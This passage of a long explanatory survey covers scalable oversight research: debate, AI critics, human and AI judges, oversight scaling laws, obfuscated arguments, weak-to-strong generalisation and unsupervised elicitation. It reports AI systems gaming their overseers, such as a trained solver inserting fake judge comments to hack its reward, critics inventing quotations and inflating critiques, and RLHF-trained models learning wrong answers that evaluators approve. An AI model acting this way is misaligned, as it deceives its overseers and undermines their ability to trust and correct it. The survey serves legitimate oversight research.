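Only the three large gains are statistically significant. In all five pairs the debaters could solve more problems than the judge, so being the better solver wasn't enough to produce a large gain. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling them apart. The judge also checked much less itself once there was a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence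 in itself.

The experiment had only five pairs, and the two conditions were always present or absent together, so it can't show which one matters more. But a team could measure both on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. The benefit came mostly from catching bad work, since judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate and cost less.

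Critiques also help people who review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out problems in code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critic models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

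The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and may persuade her to change code that was fine. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. False alarms matter most when the work is usually good, as in the earlier example, where they outnumbered the real catches.

### Do people benefit more than AI judges?

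The largest recent study with human judges gives debate some support, though less than its title suggests. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Each person chose between a true and a false claim, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the debaters and consultants, and they had no hidden text to quote. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

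Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the judges may still have ended up no better than chance, which is 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 judges, so its final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Because these judges started well below 50%, some of the improvement could have come from unsure people changing their guesses. The final difference between debate and consultancy, about nine points, is too small to be conclusive with groups of this size.

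Debate had mixed effects on AI judges:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a much smaller model, are statistically significant. But most of these judges already had the right answer at the start, and all except Gemma ended up far more accurate than the human judges. Someone choosing a judge would care more about its final accuracy than about how much it improved.

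The researchers also gave AI judges false beliefs in half of the cases, to put them in a position more like the human participants'. Accuracy then started near 50%. It rose by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, and barely changed for the other three large models. Some AI judges can therefore correct a false belief through debate. However, GPT-5.2, the one that had gained significantly without assigned beliefs, became even less accurate when it started with a false belief.

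Carro and colleagues also tried several judges per debate. When they combined people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best human result in the study. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion among AI judges made some panels less accurate and others more accurate. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Different models probably share fewer errors than copies of one model do.

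### Training with debate

The experiments described so far used models that had already been trained. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded by a judge over thousands of steps tends to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of "yes" votes. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution, and its reward was the share of "no" votes. The same model played solver and critic, and learned from both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

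Without a critic, the model learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while rewards kept rising.

With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the decline matters more, because a team without the correct answers would have seen only the rising rewards and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

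In early runs, the critic also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this leaves little room to explain a subtle error. They think training with debate will lead to such manipulation unless the rules prevent it. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward led it to object to them anyway.

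With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped this judge but made no difference with the standard one. According to the paper, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also made the solver more accurate, but its critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

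These results complicate the earlier finding that persuasive debaters lead to truthful verdicts. Choosing the best of 16 arguments gives a debater far less opportunity to discover tricks than thousands of training steps do. Khan and colleagues also gave the judge quotations she could trust, whereas the critic in the maths experiment could fabricate quotations.

### How large can the gap between overseer and system be?

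A weaker judge may manage a slightly more capable model and fail with a much more capable one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on this gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and give each an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

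p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%. These ratings measure skill in one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. This is an awkward measure of ability because it is based on human approval. They acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect how well a model suits people's preferences.

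They then fit a line with two bends to relate general ability g to skill in the game. Below g₁, a model can't really play, and extra ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, its skill rises linearly. Above g₂, it has mastered the game and stops improving. The slope of the middle part can differ between overseers and the systems they oversee. If the overseers' slope is steeper, oversight gets easier as general ability rises.

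Debate seemed to do well by this measure. On a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better than less capable ones.

The model also describes chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, both slopes are 1, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. Splitting the gap evenly gives these chances of success:

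| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 500 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 200 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 85% | 19% |

Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so beyond a certain number, adding steps makes the chain more likely to fail. The chain helps only because overseers have an advantage over systems of equal ability. Engels and colleagues prove that without this advantage a single step is best, and in this example a single step would almost always fail. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but one overseer may pass its faults on to the next.

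The fitted curves predict that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the gap in general ability is 400 points. This was the highest figure among the four games studied, but a debate has only two sides, so a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. The curves therefore predict almost no benefit from debate at that gap. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it is a projection from simplified games with models that researchers had told to deceive.

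### Superhuman debaters and questions without known answers

Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because they had known answers to check against, from exam papers, readers of a story, software tests or reference solutions. Nobody has measured whether debate leads to the truth on a question whose answer nobody knows. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking* describes whether its results extend to tasks without verifiable answers as the most critical open question about them. A critic has less definite evidence to point to when the argument is about whether a research direction is promising than when it is about a maths problem, and a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one.

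The debaters also had only a limited kind of advantage over the judges. In the experiments with hidden stories, their only advantage was having read the text, and a judge could have removed it by reading the story. In the later experiments, the debaters were stronger models than the judges, but they debated problems that people or programs could already check. No experiment has tested debaters who understand a subject better than every available expert, and sandwiching can't test this because it needs experts who are better than the model.

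More capable debaters might also find dishonest strategies that debaters so far haven't. Michael and colleagues note that their judges may have succeeded partly because the dishonest side made mistakes. Most of the AI debaters had received training that encourages honesty, and they argued for false answers only because researchers assigned them. Engels and colleagues left out the possibility that two capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other.

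## What are the known difficulties of scalable oversight?

A critic can detect that work is wrong without being able to locate the error. A model trained on approval can learn to produce wrong answers that people approve. Adding more AI judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Anyone who has one AI system check another also needs a reason to trust the checker. Researchers have partial remedies for each difficulty, and most work best where people can still find out the truth some other way.

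### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob won the debate about 1,000 answers because he could count the flattering answers in each half, so he always knew which of Alice's counts was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, he knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong.

The clearest example comes from arithmetic. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes to get N. A quick test shows that N isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime.

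1. She divides all the numbers that might be the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
2. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false. He doesn't know which, so he picks a range at random.
3. Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
4. They continue until they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides N.

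There are roughly 10³⁰⁰ candidates, so the debate lasts about 300 rounds, and Bob has to guess right in every one. The judge will almost certainly end up with a number that doesn't divide N, and Alice will win with a false claim.

Bob could win this debate by explaining the test, but in research he may have nothing as convincing to show. Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument that the retrained model in the flattery project will stay candid after release. Bob has seen similar remedies fail on four earlier models and is fairly sure that she is wrong, but he can't identify which step is wrong. If one step is wrong and the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. If she misses it, she sees exactly what she would see if the argument were sound. Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about any long argument.

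Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a long, intricate argument with hard-to-find flaws for every question they were studying, and honest arguments could be just as long and intricate. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well these arguments would have held up. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) think some debate training would probably drift towards the problem, because it arose unprompted. Amplification has the same weakness, because a decomposition can include a subquestion that the model can't answer.

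Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. For a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, and debate would lose most of the efficiency that made it attractive.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. This keeps the savings because Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

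1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
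4. Alice picks one part to break down further, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. At the last level, a human judgement settles whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low.

In the debate about N, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can gain only by picking a range for which 90% is clearly too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so her gains and losses cancel out on average. If N were prime, all ten claims would be true, and if Alice knew this, she could gain by saying that 90% was too low.

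She wouldn't gain much, though, because Bob's estimates are only ten points off. With ten small errors, he has made a certain conclusion look impossible. To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments that don't depend so delicately on their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition ρ-stability. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

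When ten claims all have to be true, ρ is 10, and for a chain of 1,000 steps it is 1,000. But in the earlier example, where two-thirds of the papers support a statistical assumption, ρ is only 4 however many papers there are, because Bob would have to cast doubt on a quarter of the supporting papers to overturn the majority.

An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller the reward, the more debates a developer has to run before training can distinguish honesty from dishonesty.

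Stability matters only for getting true claims accepted. An honest estimator can still win on average against a prover who makes false claims, even if the prover's argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. When the protocol fails, it therefore tends to reject something true, which is usually the safer mistake. But it would reject a correct safety argument that needed all of its 1,000 steps. Most mathematical proofs also depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that programs could check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate could handle the rest.

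This is the best reply so far to obfuscated arguments, but it is only theoretical, and the paper contains no experiments. The researchers have since corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does would require knowing the right answers. The upper limit on the computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so going from five parts to ten multiplies that limit by about 65,000. The prover also has to be able to tell whether each part of its argument is true, which it often can't in open-ended research.

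### Training against human approval

Selecting the work that a judge rates highest tends to favour work the judge has overrated, and training repeats this selection thousands of times. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how this affects human evaluators when nobody has told the model to deceive them.

The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one based on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked code. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes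 to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

| | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

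The models gave hardly any more right answers than before, so most of the extra approval went to wrong ones. Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose half of all programs are right and evaluators approve 80% of those. If they also approve 29.6% of the wrong programs, 73% of approved programs are right. If they approve 47.9% of the wrong programs, this falls to 63%.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When models were rewarded for actual correctness instead, they gave more right answers and their wrong answers misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

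The size of the effect is less certain. Evaluators had three minutes per story, too little time to read one, and did only slightly better than a coin flip before training. Only ten students judged the programs, and the p-value for the increase in their errors was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The models were also very small by current standards. Reviewers with more time might make fewer errors, but a more capable model might mislead them more.

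The obvious remedy is to reward correctness, which requires knowing which answers are correct. Shlegeris suggests that on tasks where a careful expert would get the right answer, a developer could use fewer labels and spend more time on each. Critiques and debate might also help, although Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Searching the model's internal activity for signs of deception didn't work here. The method used was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a deliberately corrupted model, but did little better than guessing on this model's flawed code.

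### When the system is more persuasive than the expert

Current AI systems are also better than skilled people at changing minds in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved them by about 13.

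The debaters then practised for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The practice narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

People were poor at noticing false claims. Listeners' feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

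These listeners were survey participants chatting about policy, not engineers with a dataset and a professional duty to check it. The effect also faded from about 13 points to 2 over a median of ten months, though that would help little if a reviewer approved a model the same afternoon. An AI system's persuasiveness matters even if the system has no hidden objective, because it can argue just as well for an honest mistake.

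Limiting length and speed is a promising remedy, since it removed the AI's advantage in this study. Google DeepMind's researchers also had to cap the length of critiques when they trained models with debate. An opponent who can answer back may also help. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports preliminary support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but leaves open whether this will hold for highly capable systems. Its debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, which helps a judge only when those beliefs are true.

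### Can AI judges recognise bad research?

AI judges miss many errors in research, even though they don't run out of time. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the work of agents that search for information and write long reports. The researchers introduced a single error into the record of an agent's work or its final report, for example by leaving out a piece of evidence. The judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered version.

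The best judge for each type of error gave the original a higher score in 45.7% of cases for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in reports. Ties counted as failures, so these figures don't mean that the judges were guessing. One model scored 0% on reasoning errors. The judges were especially poor at verifying evidence, which matters a great deal in research.

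The altered versions read as smoothly as the originals, so a judge couldn't succeed by preferring better writing. In ordinary use, such a preference could itself cause errors. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long, and an AI judge trained on such approval could learn to favour the same qualities.

Judges did much better when they assessed one step or passage at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 24.1% to 55.4%, and GPT-5.4's success rate on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3%. Some problems, such as a report that drifts off its topic, were easier to see in the whole text, so a team would probably want both kinds of check. Accuracy fell when judges had to pick out the original from a group that also contained several flawed versions, a task closer to choosing between many agents'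 results. The models in this test date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Five people with research experience looked at an AI judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria, and all five found them reasonable for 88.6% of the criteria. However, the study covered only ten reports, and the reviewers saw the judge's verdict and reasons before giving their own. Analysts in a similar position in Anthropic's trial mostly went along with an agent's reasoning. Both results could be right, because a judge that overlooks an error may still write a reasonable assessment of everything else.

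Comparing the judge with independent human ratings avoids this problem, but people disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), people who rated reports from four research agents agreed with one another 68.44% of the time. An AI judge could agree with them just as often and still miss what a specialist would notice. Wang and colleagues inserted known errors into reports so that they could measure what judges miss without relying on anyone's overall opinion.

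### Why a hundred judges may be little better than ten

Averaging the verdicts of many unreliable judges works less well when the judges make the same mistakes.

Let k judges score the same piece of work. Each score has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², the average squared size of the error. Let ρ now stand for the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k terms of σ², one for each judge, and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides the sum by k, and so divides its variance by k²:

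variance of the average error = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

More judges shrink only the second term in the last expression. The first, ρσ², stays the same however many judges there are.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.55σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.109σ² | 0.505σ² |

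If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten judges to a hundred reduces the variance of their average score from 0.55σ² to 0.505σ², where σ² is the variance of a single judge's score. This costs ten times as much but reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only about 4%. Even a hundred such judges are slightly less accurate than two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the errors of copies of one model given the same instructions could easily be more strongly correlated.

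It is therefore useful to look for judges that make different errors. Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are as good as ten with a correlation of 0.5. This fits the finding by Carro and colleagues that discussion helped panels of different models and hurt a panel of identical ones. Different models may still share errors because developers train them on similar text and human preferences. The same arithmetic applies to several safety studies that rest on one assumption.

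The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so adding judges does not reduce a bias they all share. The worst case is a mistake that neither the judges nor the agent they assess can recognize, because the agent will keep making it and the judges won't catch it.

A team can estimate how correlated its judges' mistakes are by planting errors and seeing whether the judges miss the same ones. This test is cheap and worth doing before paying for a large panel, but it works only for the kinds of errors that people think to plant.

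### Who checks the checker?

An AI system that helps people oversee research has to be trustworthy itself, and if people can't assess it unaided, they need another system to help them. To stop this regress, developers could start with systems weak enough for people to check directly, and have each generation help oversee the next. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes describes amplification as a series of models like this, each of which learns to imitate a person working with the previous one.

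Weakness is a good reason to trust an overseer's intentions, because a model that can't plan several steps ahead can hardly be carrying out a secret plan. But a weak overseer may also fail to understand what a stronger system has done. If developers keep using the same overseer, the gap between it and the systems it oversees grows with every generation. If they replace it with a stronger one, they lose their original reason for trusting the overseer and have to rely on the previous generation's judgement of the new one.

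The approach can work if people can test the first system on the kind of work it will oversee, and if each overseer catches faults faster than new ones arise. Checking code against a clear specification might meet both conditions. The approach fails if people and the first system share a misconception, because nobody in the chain has a reason to question it. It also fails if a system behaves well only because it recognises the test, since its overseer will then approve it for the wrong reason. A small risk of failure at each generation accumulates, as it did in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled.

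Debate tries to stop the regress without trusting either system, by giving each a reason to expose the other's faults. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, expresses the hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a person fully understood, with the models as tools for reaching that understanding. This is realistic if the dispute comes down to whether answer 668 flatters the user. It is harder to see what a person could check at the end of a debate about which research direction will matter in five years.

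When an assistant reports a flaw, a person can check it, so she needs much less trust in the assistant than when it reports none. Safety decisions usually depend on reports that nothing is wrong, because a company releases a model when its checks have found no serious problem.

If a critic finds most of the errors planted to test it, that is some evidence that the results it passes are correct. Suppose 10% of results are wrong, and the critic finds 95 of 100 planted errors and raises no false alarms. If it is equally good at finding real errors, a result it passes has only about a 0.6% chance of being wrong. If it finds only half of the real errors, because they are subtler than the planted ones, the chance is about 5%. A critic with a hidden objective could also report every error it recognised as planted but withhold an important real one.

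## Can people supervise easy tasks and rely on generalisation for hard ones?

People can reliably judge work such as short proofs, small programs and answers to questions they have already settled. A developer could train a model only on work of this kind and rely on generalisation, meaning that what the model learns carries over to work nobody can judge. This would save a great deal of human attention, because a few thousand careful labels on easy cases could shape the model's behaviour on any number of hard ones, but people would be delegating judgement of the hard cases entirely.

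Training on easy tasks might generalise to hard ones because the model already learned a lot in pretraining, when it was trained to predict huge amounts of text. A model that can write a complicated program after pretraining probably has some grasp of whether the program does what the user asked. The labels on easy tasks then only have to elicit, or bring out, this knowledge rather than teach the model what good code is.

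### Weak-to-strong supervision

Researchers can't test this directly on systems far abler than people, because nobody could mark the results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model trains on the labels of a weaker one. The weak model plays the part of the people. The researchers, who were then at OpenAI, proceeded in three steps:

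1. They trained a small model on correct answers to make a weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with mistakes, and a strong model trained on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with full supervision.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the fully supervised strong model that the method closes:

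PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the fully supervised strong model gets 90%, and the strong model trained on the weak model's labels gets 75%. PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the strong model trained on weak labels did no better than the weak model, and 1 if it matched the fully supervised one.

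PGR does not show which mistakes remain, and it is unstable when the gap is small. If full supervision raised accuracy only from 60% to 62%, a one-point change in the model's accuracy would change PGR by 0.5.

### What the OpenAI experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

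| Task | What the model had to do | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Choose between two answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps |
| Reward modelling | Predict which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

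Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which is surprising because the training only rewarded them for agreeing. But in chess, larger students recovered less of the performance gap, which is a bad sign for a method that has to work with increasingly capable models. Adding two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student helped in chess, but made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

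Adding a term to the training objective helped more on the language tasks. The term rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the weak label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But it rewards confident disagreement whether or not the student is right, so it would also reinforce any misconception the student acquired in pretraining.

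Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, did worst. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open, but their experiments suggest two explanations. First, the relevant concept may not have been prominent in the student's own representation of the text. When the student first practised predicting the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without seeing which answers people preferred, PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Second, the student learned its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, and stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.05 to PGR. Together the two changes brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but choosing the best moment required the correct answers.

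### Copying the supervisor or doing what it meant

A student can fit its supervisor's labels by learning the intended task or by learning to predict what the supervisor would say. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the supervisor is right 60% of the time. A student that imitates the supervisor perfectly is also right 60% of the time, so its PGR is 0. Another student learns the intended task and is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the supervisor's. It agrees with the supervisor on only 58% of questions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A developer who could only mark the students against the supervisor's labels would therefore give the imitator 100% and the better student 58%.

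The students in the OpenAI experiments did some of both. With ordinary training, they often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers doubt that it would hold when people are the supervisors. The students' pretraining had not taught them to predict the quirks of small models, whereas a model pretrained on human writing has had much practice at predicting people, including their mistakes. Many of the test questions had probably also appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit than knowledge that no one has written down.

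In the flattery project, the labellers might mistake an opening objection for candour. A capable model could then learn either what candour is or only what this team calls candid, and the second would fit the labels better.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels only for tasks that people can judge correctly, so that the model has few human mistakes to copy. Even with perfect labels, though, the model could learn to predict either what is true or what people would say, because the two give the same label wherever people are right. The difference would appear only on the hard tasks.

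Early results were good. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy examples with models trained on hard ones, using seven measures of difficulty such as school grade. The models trained on easy examples often did relatively well on hard ones, and sometimes as well as the models trained on hard examples. The researchers argue that easy data can be the better choice, because hard examples cost more to label and their labels contain more errors.

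In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues found much less transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models and divided each of six datasets into ten levels. They then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, until some models did worse than they had without the training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby levels but poorly from the sixth level up.

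The two papers measure different things. Kordi and colleagues report that the questions that are hard for models are mostly not the ones that people rate as hard. Oversight depends on whether people can judge the answers, and a set of questions that people find easy may include many that are hard for models. Such a set may cover a wider range of difficulty for models than the easiest tenth in this experiment, so the results don't rule the approach out. They do mean that a developer can't assume that a task only slightly harder for people than the training tasks is also only slightly harder for the model.

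The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained models on problems whose underlying networks had at most 14 nodes and links in total. They report that every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on larger problems, and that a form of reinforcement learning worked best. But a larger network problem is mostly a longer version of a small one, whereas deciding whether an experiment's results apply to a future model may differ in kind from the tasks that people can mark.

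### Eliciting answers without labels

Unsupervised elicitation does without labels altogether, and so can't pick up the mistakes in them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model. (Its lead author also led the study in which models learned to mislead evaluators.) The method gives each set of labels a score:

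U = α × M − I

M measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is the sum, over all examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an example's label, given the other labelled examples. The term I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The number α sets the weight of M relative to I. Without I, the search could raise M by giving every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

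Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search builds up the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and have the model label it, with the labelled ones as a guide.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and take the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only sometimes, and less and less often as the search goes on.
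5. Repeat, revisiting earlier labels, then fine-tune the model on the finished set.

One of the paper's examples has four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. For a model that already has the concept of harmlessness, the first two claims support each other, so marking both as true gets a high score, even though nobody has told the model the answer to either.

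The results were very close to those from training or prompting a model with reference labels. On the task of comparing assistant answers, ICM did better than using labels from individual human annotators.

| Task | Accuracy with reference or human labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
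| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the last task, so the method elicited an ability that human labels would not have. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another reward model did the scoring, so this comparison also relied on an AI judge.

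ICM can find only concepts already salient to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. In the flattery project, ICM would apply whatever notion of flattery the model already had rather than the team's own rule.

### Follow-ups in 2026

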